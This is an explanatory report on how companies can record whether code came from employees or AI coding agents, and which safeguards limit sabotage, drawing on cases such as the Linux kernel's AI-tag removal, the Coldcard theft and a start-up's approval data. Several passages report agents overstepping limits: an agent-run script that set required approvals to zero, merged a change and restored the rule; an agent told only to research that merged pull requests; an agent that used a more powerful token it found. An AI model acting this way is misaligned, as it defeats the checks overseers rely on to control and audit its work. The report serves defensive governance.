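About 30 leading kernel developers agreed to drop the label requirement at a meeting in Prague on October 8, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Of the 18,533 changes made for Linux 7.3 by then, only 1,884 (about 10%) carried the tag. Some contributors had never read the rule. Others knew about it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash, and Torvalds thought many were ashamed. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) described the removal as still a proposal on October 16, but the kernel documentation no longer includes the attribution rule. Agents still may not sign off on changes, and the submitter is still fully responsible for them.

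One maintainer at the meeting, Dave Airlie, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. If the same were true of patches, about 16,680 of the 18,533 would have involved AI, including about 89% of those without a tag. A reviewer would have learned almost nothing from a missing tag, because it would have lowered the probability of AI help by only about one percentage point.

In July, Greg Kroah-Hartman had defended the tag as a "signal" for reviewers, and said of anyone who lied when asked about it, "that's on them". By October he supported removing it. The tag had been hard to enforce from the start. A developer replying to Brauner's proposal wrote that people can deny using AI even when a patch shows many signs of it, because "there is no definite proof", and that this had probably already happened.

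*Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on the blog LPAR, says that when terrible defects are found, nobody will now be able to tell easily whether they came from AI-generated code. That is true, but nobody could tell from the tags before either, because nine in ten patches were unlabelled.

Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, and people at the meeting suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* encourage contributors to name their tools and to include the prompts if a few short ones generated most of the code. A prompt would be far more useful to an investigator than the word "LLM". However, a cover letter isn't normally part of the commit, so she would have to find it in the mailing list's archive.

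### Other projects' rules

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of contribution guidelines, describes projects that ask for more detail. Contributors to picoclaw, an open-source AI assistant, must put every pull request into one of three classes: fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. Choosing a class is easier than answering an open question, but the third class includes both work that used a few AI suggestions and work that used none. Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud systems, asks agents and the people running them to declare themselves in the pull request's title "for expedited processing". Offering faster handling may work better than threatening rejection, since contributors who expect trouble have a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

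Both rules put the information in the pull request, which belongs to the hosting service. If the project moves to another host and copies only its Git history, the information can disappear. The study also found it unclear whether contributors follow such rules.

### How many people disclose AI use?

The available figures suggest that few contributors disclose AI use. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined 11 quantum computing projects and 8 other scientific projects written in Python. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of the pull requests from 2026 disclosed AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median project of the other group. All eight of the other projects ask contributors to disclose it, while only three of the quantum projects do, so asking may help, though the rate was still low where every project asked. Some of the pull requests without a disclosure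 presumably involved no AI, but the study treats its rates as a lower bound on actual use.

A single person can distort such figures. In one of the projects, half of the commits made in 2026 disclosed AI use, and one maintainer had made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

*The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found a much higher rate. Of the 14,300 commits it covers, 29.5% clearly credited an AI with generating or helping with the code. However, 95.2% mentioned an AI tool, often just because the change concerned one, as in "add Copilot support", so the 29.5% doesn't show how often ordinary commits credit AI.

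### Can software detect AI-written code?

If people don't disclose AI use, a company could try to detect it from the code. *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code* (Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors and found that they did poorly. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2025) trained better ones, and the best reached an F1 score of about 83 out of 100. (The F1 score falls when a detector misses AI-written code and when it flags human-written code.) Both studies used models that are long out of date, so the results may not carry over to current agents.

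Even a fairly good detector of agent-written code would be poor evidence against an employee. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 80% of both agent-written and hand-written changes, and a company has 1,000 changes, 900 of them by agents. The detector will label 260 changes as hand-written, of which people wrote 80 and agents wrote 180. So when its label contradicts an employee's claim that the model wrote her code, the label will be wrong 69% of the time. Short changes are even harder to classify, because one line contains very little style to analyse.

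### Co-author lines

Disclosure is much more common when the software does it automatically. Claude Code attaches a line beginning "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the commits it makes, often with the model's version. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used this line to collect 7,786,771 commits by 185,517 people over 13 months. Ana's commit would keep her name as author and gain one more trailer:

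```
Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

The line takes Ana no effort and doesn't depend on her memory. But it is only text, which she could have deleted or written herself, and no one at Anthropic confirms it. It also appears only when the agent makes the commit. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits in 203 student projects and found no such lines, even though some students named AI tools in their project descriptions. Presumably many had copied code from a chatbot and committed it themselves.

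*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses account logins, author names, author email addresses and co-author lines to find AI-written commits. The login is the strongest clue because the hosting service checks it, whereas anyone can type the other three.

### Accounts and keys for agents

A company can give the agent its own account and its own key, as GitHub does for Copilot's cloud agent. Ana's commit would then carry a signature she couldn't have made:

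```
Author:          Coding agent <agent@shop>
Co-authored-by:  Ana Berg <ana@shop>
Signature:       made with the agent service's key
```

This is good evidence that the change came through the agent's service, provided the key stays on a server that Ana doesn't control. If the key is on her laptop, she can use it as easily as the agent can. In either case, the service's administrators can falsify the record. Ana's name is trustworthy only if the service adds it from her login, because otherwise somebody could type a colleague's name into the request.

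Separate accounts take more work than trailers because somebody has to set them up, decide what each can access and renew the keys. The company also has to stop agents from submitting work through employees' accounts, or its history will still contain agent-written commits that look human-written. Many developers would find that rule a nuisance, since running an agent on their own computer is convenient.

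### Recording each line

Ana may have edited the agent's work before committing it, and a single label on the commit can't show which lines are hers. Git's "git blame" command shows which commit last changed each line, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change.

Agent Trace is an open specification for filling that gap, proposed by the company behind the Cursor agent. According to Cursor's *Agent Trace*, a record can attribute individual lines to a model and link them to the conversation that produced them. For the refund repair, it might look like this in simplified form:

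```
refunds.py, lines 40-52:  AI, model name and version, conversation 318
refunds.py, line 53:      human
```

If line 53 leaks customers' payment details, this record is strong evidence against the claim that the model wrote that line. If the leak is in line 47, the record supports Ana.

How far to trust a record depends on where it came from. The specification doesn't say where companies should store the records, as a developer complains in a short note on Agent Trace (2026). One tool based on the specification, *agent-trace CLI*, first writes them to a folder on the developer's computer and can later share them as Git notes, which are comments attached to a commit. A note isn't part of the commit, so someone can change it without changing the commit's identifier. Another tool, *agentdiff 0.1.30*, records the agent, the model, an excerpt from the prompt and the line numbers, and adds a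 cryptographic signature to each record. The signature makes later tampering detectable, but if it was made on Ana's computer, she could have altered the record before signing it.

Cursor also sells companies a dashboard that estimates how much of their committed code its AI wrote. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* explains that the dashboard matches committed lines against the AI's output. This comparison happens inside Cursor's product and covers only that product, so if an employee also used another agent, the employee would appear to have typed that agent's code.

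Line-by-line records have two further gaps. When the agent writes a line and Ana corrects one character, neither the label "AI" nor "human" is quite right. A deleted line also leaves nothing to label, so if a person or agent deletes the check that stops a refund from going to the wrong account, an investigator has to compare the file before and after the change and find out who or what made that edit.

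### Linking a commit to its transcript

A link to the session transcript gives an investigator the employee's instructions as well as the resulting code, which is why GitHub's addition of such links to Copilot's commits was more useful than any trailer. In Ana's commit, it could be one more line:

```
Session:  318, fingerprint 9c41e7...
```

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the transcript. If anyone later changes a word of the transcript, its new fingerprint won't match the recorded one. But the recorded fingerprint can't show whether someone edited the transcript beforehand. Ana could have done so if her computer held the transcript until she committed the code, but not if the agent sent each message to the employer's server as the session ran.

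The developer who wrote the note on Agent Trace has his coding agent produce a transcript of each session and attach it to the pull request. This takes little effort and lets reviewers read the instructions along with the code. The software should make the transcript by copying the session, though, because the model's own account could be as unreliable as the apology at PocketOS.

### Signed build records

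All these designs concern source code, but customers use the finished program, and someone can add harmful code between the source and the finished program. Three related projects deal with that stage. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for how trustworthy a build process is. In-toto provides a format for signed statements about each step, so a company can check that the files leaving one step are the files that entered the next. Sigstore makes signing easier by checking a person's or program's login, issuing a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes, and listing the signature in a public log.

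When the retailer releases Ana's repair, its build server would produce a signed statement along these lines:

```
Program:     refund service, version 4.2, fingerprint 51bd0a...
Built from:  Ana's commit
Built by:    the company's build server
```

A build record from an independent server proves that a particular program came from a particular commit. In the XZ Utils case, a crucial part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public Git history, and such a record would have made the mismatch obvious. It wouldn't reveal sabotage in the commit itself, because a build server compiles harmful code the same way it compiles any other code.

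At SLSA's lowest level, the record only has to exist, and a developer could forge it. At the higher levels, a hosted build service signs it with a key that developers can't reach, so a forger would have to compromise or administer that service. The main work is moving every release onto such a service and then checking the records, because signatures stop forged records only if someone checks them.

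### A saboteur and an honest developer

Two imaginary employees show how much these designs differ. One types a harmful line herself and either leaves out the AI label or falsely credits an agent. The other is honest and needs to prove that her agent added the line without her asking.

| Record | The saboteur | The honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer or co-author line | Can omit it or invent it | Gets little help, because she could have typed it |
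| Her own signature | Ties the commit to her key, whatever the label | Gets no help, because it covers the agent's lines too |
| Agent's account, with the key on a server | Can't sign her own commit as the agent | Can prove that the agent submitted the change, but not why |
| Line records made on her computer | May be able to alter them first | Gets some support, which others may doubt |
| Transcript saved on a server during the session | Has no session to match her false label | Can show that she never asked for the line |
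| Signed build record | Loses the chance to tamper with the release unnoticed | Can clear herself if the harm entered after her commit |

A saboteur who omits the label may still be able to blame an agent later. If only 10% of changes carry a label, she can say that an agent wrote the line and she forgot to mention it, like nearly everyone else. Forgetting is less plausible if the software adds the label automatically. If agents can submit code only through their own accounts, a commit from her account is one she has accepted as her own work, though she could still have copied a line from a chatbot.

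The false label is the more dangerous trick because it creates evidence in advance for the excuse that an agent wrote the harmful line. Trailers make this easy, but a transcript on a server makes it much harder, since an investigator can search it and find that no agent produced the line. The saboteur could still ask an agent to write the line, but the transcript would then probably include the request.

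A maintainer can also remove a developer's disclosure. Corbet reported that at least one kernel maintainer was stripping Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them. The project's history would not have shown that a contributor had declared an agent's help, and she would have needed her original email to prove it.

For Ana's refund repair, the commit should name her as the person who asked for it and the agent as the author, give the model's exact version, and include the transcript's number and fingerprint. The agent's service should add and sign this information, because neither Ana nor a colleague who dislikes her should be able to write it by hand. The pull request already records who approved the change. The prompts and the agent's reasoning belong in the transcript, since a commit history is copied to every developer's computer and is very hard to erase.

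### Who can change or delete the evidence?

Storing transcripts on a server protects them from Ana, but not from the people who run the server. A third of the insiders in CERT's 15 cases of sabotage through programming were system administrators. One common precaution is to use storage that allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Another is to chain the entries as Git does and regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, so that an administrator can't rewrite old entries unnoticed.

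The employer may also have a reason to alter or delete the transcript, if it would rather blame an employee than its own deadlines. If Ana received the transcript's fingerprint when she submitted the code, she could use it to show whether a transcript the employer later produced had been edited. The fingerprint wouldn't help if the employer had deleted the transcript, because nobody can reconstruct a conversation from its fingerprint. To guard against deletion, she would need someone independent, such as an outside auditor, to keep a copy.

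Companies often delete logs after a month or a few months, which is too soon because some of the sabotaged code in CERT's cases was still doing harm months or years after the change. Companies should probably keep transcripts of sessions that changed important code for as long as the code is in use, plus some time for investigations.

Storing the transcripts is cheap. If 1,000 employees each ran ten two-megabyte sessions a day on 250 days a year, they would need five terabytes a year, which fits on a single hard disk. The greater risk is that the transcripts contain passwords and customers' details that agents read as they work, which makes a large archive attractive to thieves. A company that keeps one for years has to remove these secrets or encrypt them.

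### Staff privacy

A transcript also contains everything the employee typed, including basic questions she would be embarrassed to ask a colleague, complaints about her manager and perhaps remarks about her health.

European data protection rules require employers to have a legitimate purpose for collecting these records, to tell staff about the collection, and to keep only what they need for only as long as they need it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights sided with an engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him for sending them from a work account. It found that Romania's courts had failed to establish whether the company had warned him in advance about the monitoring and its extent. US employers generally have more freedom to monitor work computers.

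A company can keep transcripts without routinely reading them. It could encrypt them, open them only for a specific incident and with the agreement of two people from different departments, and log each access. The employee should be able to read her own transcripts at any time, since she may need them herself. Managers should have no access for appraisals. If they used transcripts to find out who asks too many simple questions, employees would take those questions to chatbots on their own phones, and investigators would not have those conversations when the next incident occurred.

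## Which safeguards work whoever wrote the code?

Transcripts and signed records mostly help after a harmful change has done damage. Other safeguards can block the change, or limit what it destroys, before anyone knows whether a person or an agent wrote it. Most of these safeguards are older than coding agents. Cappelli and colleagues thought that controls on changes might have exposed the tampering in all 15 of their cases.

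### Six safeguards

| Safeguard | Malicious employee | Careless employee | Model error | Outsider's hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | Stops her if the colleague spots the harm | Stops it if the colleague reads more closely than she did | Stops it if the flaw is visible in the code | Stops it if the result looks out of place |
| Separation of duties | Stops her releasing the change alone | Prevents a hasty release | Keeps the agent from releasing its own work | Keeps a misled agent from releasing its own work |
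| Narrow, short-lived agent credentials | Little help if her own access is broad | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
| Independent tests | Catch only harm that the tests trigger | Catch many ordinary bugs | Catch many ordinary bugs | Catch only harm that the tests trigger |
| Staged release | Limits harm that shows early | Limits harm that shows early | Limits harm that shows early | Limits harm that shows early |
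| Tested backups | Restore data if she can't reach them | Restore data | Restore data if the agent can't reach them | Restore data if the agent can't reach them |

A second person's approval should apply only to the version of the code that person saw. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied twelve weeks of changes at Bashi AI, a London start-up where he leads an engineering team of three. After the company began enforcing its approval rule, GitHub cancelled approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the code had changed since it was approved. Many of these changes were routine updates, but without the cancellations anyone could have added harmful code after the review.

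Separation of duties means that no one person can both make a sensitive change and release it. Trezor, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, describes its own safeguards in *Lessons from the Coldcard incident*. It doesn't accept a software change that only the author has reviewed, and signing a release takes several keys held by different people. A saboteur there would need an accomplice or a flaw that her colleagues miss.

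OWASP recommends giving agents credentials that expire quickly and cover only the current task. This wouldn't have been enough at PocketOS, where the agent found a more powerful token in a file, so an employer also has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach. Narrow credentials for the agent do little to stop a malicious employee who can run the same command herself.

Withholding a permission from an agent is more reliable than giving it a written rule, which it can ignore. Bashi AI's agents worked through Manji's GitHub account, which had permission to change the approval rule. On September 29, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. The team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but 35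 of them existed only as text that a later agent might read. Anthropic also puts its security guidelines into files that its agents load, which probably prevents some model errors.

Tests are independent only if they don't repeat the programmer's mistake. OWASP warns that tests written by the agent that wrote the code provide no independent assurance. For Ana Berg's refund repair, a colleague could use the shop's refund policy to write a test that requests the same refund twice and checks that the shop pays only once. That would catch a failed repair whoever was at fault. It wouldn't catch something like Davis Lu's kill switch, which was triggered by his removal from the company's directory, because no ordinary test would have removed him.

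In a staged release, the retailer first gives the new version to a small share of its customers. If it has 200,000 customers and starts with 1%, a leak noticed at that stage exposes at most 2,000 people. This doesn't help if the harm appears only after that stage, and some of the code in CERT's cases lay dormant for months.

Backups matter most when all other safeguards have failed, but they can restore only deleted or damaged data, not recall stolen data. The company also has to practise restoring them. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 didn't discover that a backup had failed until it needed one. The backups also need separate credentials, so that whoever or whatever deletes the live data can't delete the copies too.

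### Does review still work when agents write the code?

Most of these safeguards can prevent or limit damage without anyone reading the code, but approval works only if someone reads it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). About 61% had no recorded review. AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest, so a person took part in a recorded review of about 16% of the total.

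The comparison with human programmers is less alarming, because in projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. But about 26% of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI, such as an order to fix an error, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work. Duma and colleagues counted even "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, so the figures are weak evidence of how closely anyone read the code. Volunteer projects may also differ from companies that require approval.

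*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises another study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. They may have reviewed the AI-generated code more carefully, or it may have needed more correction.

Three other studies from 2026 measured how often AI reviewers raise the same problems as people.

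| Study | What it tested | Share of people's points that the AI also found |
|---|---|---|
| *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) | ChatGPT on 179 pull requests | 10% |
| *SWE-PRBench* (2026) | Eight models on 350 pull requests | At most 31% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) | Review tools, using tests based on people's comments | About 40% |

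The differences don't show a trend, because the studies used different code and scored the answers differently. All three also treat people's comments as the correct answers, so an AI gets no credit for finding a real flaw that people missed. In the first study, ChatGPT raised many additional problems, and about 40% were meaningful, which is a good reason to use an AI reviewer as well as a person. Newer models may do better, but all eight in *SWE-PRBench* did worse when given more of the surrounding code. This is worrying because some flaws are visible only in that code.

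A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers miss different flaws. Suppose a person misses half of all flaws and an AI misses 60%. If their misses are unrelated, only 30% of flaws get past both. If the AI misses everything the person misses, half still get through. None of these studies measured how often people or AI find deliberately disguised flaws, so their percentages don't give the chance of catching a saboteur.

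Manji's two engineers described their reviewing to him in more detail. One used AI agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings. The engineer said, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff shows what a change adds and removes). Both said that review had made a difference when they tested the code against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. In one case, a test passed in the company's automatic checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer. They may have been tactful because their manager was asking the questions, but the advice is plausible. A reviewer with half an hour may learn more from trying to break the refund system than from reading a fifth of the change.

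Companies that can't manually review all their code have to choose which changes people will read. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand and increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers". This only works if the team knows which changes are critical.

### The Coldcard theft

The critical flaw in Coinkite's Coldcard devices was outside the code that reviewers usually concentrate on. A Coldcard creates the secret number that controls a bitcoin wallet, and the owner's money is safe only if nobody can guess it. In March 2021, before today's coding agents existed, Coinkite replaced the library that produced the number.

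Each device had a working hardware random number generator. The new library should have used it, but instead got its numbers from a simple software formula in MicroPython, the platform the library ran on. A safety check was supposed to stop the program from being built without the hardware generator. According to Trezor, the check tested only whether a certain setting existed, and the setting existed but was switched off.

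On one older model, the flaw cut the number of possible secrets from 2<sup>128</sup> to roughly 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, according to Bitcoin Optech (2026). An ordinary computer can try that many. Thieves began emptying wallets on July 30, 2026. Trezor puts the total stolen at about $88 million but notes that other estimates are higher, and Fortune (2026) reports $100 million or more.

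Coinkite's *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* says that the company's AI-assisted reviews of its critical code, including some in the weeks before the theft, missed the flaw. Afterwards the company checked the code with newer models, including Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6, which also missed it. Bitcoin Optech reports that once the flaw was public, several developers immediately reproduced the attack with the help of AI models, so knowing where to look evidently made a great difference.

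Other safeguards failed besides AI review. Trezor, a competitor of Coinkite, reports that someone added the faulty check directly, without a pull request. A paid audit in 2022 missed the problem but led to a change that should have fixed it. That change was also faulty, and its author merged it in a pull request of more than 250,000 lines with no publicly visible review. Coinkite may have reviewed it privately, and a second reader might have missed the flaw too, as the auditors had.

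A more reliable safeguard would have been a test that traced the random numbers back to the hardware. Trezor says it is now adding tests of this kind to its own products. The numbers looked random, so testing only for that wouldn't have helped. Coinkite says that nobody intended the flaw, but tracing the numbers to their source would also have caught a deliberate one.

A Coldcard lets its owner roll dice and type in the results, which it mixes into the secret. Customers who had entered at least 50 private rolls were safe because their secret did not depend only on Coinkite's code.

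### One person directing two agents

Having one agent review code that another wrote can catch model errors, particularly if the two agents use different models. But this isn't two-person control, because the same employee instructs both agents and decides what to do with their answers. She can overrule the reviewing agent if she intends harm, or may not read its findings if she is careless. An outsider could also mislead both agents by hiding instructions in a bug report that both read.

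At Bashi AI, such an arrangement looked like two-person control. From October 3, its rules required approval from an account other than the author's. Over the next two weeks, all 263 changes merged into the main codebase (excluding a bot's automatic updates) had that approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also showed signs of an agent's work.

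Manji stresses that he made some of the decisions on these 71 changes himself and had an agent submit them. He left others to agents and kept no record of which were which. GitHub shows the same ordinary approval by the technical lead for all of them. If one of the changes had turned out to be sabotage by a colleague, Manji would have appeared to have approved it, and he might have been unable to show that he had never seen it.

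GitHub's rule that an employee can't approve work she requested from Copilot deals with part of the problem, because GitHub can identify who made the request. It can't do so when an agent uses her account. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, accepting approvals only from a list of people, and letting only people change the approval rules. His company hadn't tried these measures when he wrote, and they depend on people keeping their login details away from their agents.

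Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let GitHub's Copilot openly approve pull requests, though the feature is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A reviewer that administrators control is more independent than one the employee runs herself, because she can't choose it or change its standing instructions. But if it is the only reviewer, no person besides her has to look at the change.

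### Did Amazon require senior approval?

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, 2026). It came after several failures of Amazon's shopping site, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. The report concerned the retail business, not the AWS incident with the Kiro agent.

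Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none had involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents that suggest otherwise. One document, prepared for a meeting, had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. In another, a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

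The two accounts may be compatible, because Amazon could be adding checks to critical systems without having a special rule for AI. A rule like the one reported would be a weak defence against sabotage. It applies only if the engineer admits to using AI, and when the Linux kernel project asked contributors to disclose AI use, only about 10% of changes carried the label. It also exempts senior staff, who often have the most access. A rule that covers every change to the payment system, regardless of who made it or which tool they used, avoids both problems.

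### Insiders at AI companies

AI companies have published more about employees who might steal their models than about employees who might sabotage their code. The usual reference on theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The report describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 is the first meant to stop insiders, along with organised cybercriminals. Levels 4 and 5 deal with attacks by the most capable states.

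The companies' safety frameworks set out what protection a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale and recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for those that could greatly speed up AI research. Level 2, by RAND's definitions, isn't designed to stop insiders.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy set out the security standard it was about to apply to its most capable model. The standard covered ordinary employees but excluded insiders working for a foreign state and "sophisticated insiders", roughly people who had or could get lasting access to the systems that process the weights. The exclusion is understandable because protecting a system from the people who run it is very hard, but those people could also do the most harm. OpenAI's April 2025 framework asks for general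 measures, such as limiting staff to the access they need, and doesn't divide insiders into covered and excluded groups. Both companies revise these documents often.

Even a perfect defence against theft wouldn't necessarily stop sabotage. Monitoring outgoing data may reveal a theft, because the thief has to get a very large file out of the company, but a saboteur can submit a small change through the normal process without taking anything out.

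### What the safeguards cost

The most obvious drawback of having a second person review changes is the time it takes. If a company merges 1,000 changes a day and the reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, review takes 250 hours, the whole working day of about 31 people. Reviewing only the most sensitive 5% would take 12.5 hours. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the approval rule took effect, but Manji warns that a backlog and other changes in the same weeks may explain much of the rise.

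Some of this time does not improve safety. One of Manji's engineers said that approving a change again after a routine update took "close to zero effort". People who click "approve" many times a day for no good reason may keep doing so when a change contains a problem. Employers may also be tempted to spend less on reviewers. Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, shortly before it promised more friction.

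Watching employees has a different drawback. In *Stripped of Agency*, first published in 2021, Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed US workers and found that those under monitoring were more likely to break rules, for instance by taking unapproved breaks or damaging property. That could be because employers monitor the staff they have reason to distrust, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave about 200 people a chance to cheat on tasks, and the half who were told they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers attribute this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own behaviour, and they found that fair treatment weakens the effect.

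The finding fits the MERIT model, in which new restrictions can deepen the grievance they were meant to contain. But cheating on a task is very different from sabotage, and monitoring also catches people.

Approval rules, narrow credentials and backups don't require an employer to read anyone's messages or guess who is angry. They are easier to accept if they apply to everyone, including administrators and founders, and are in place before anything goes wrong. An engineer who suddenly needs permission for work her colleagues can still do alone will reasonably conclude that her employer suspects her.
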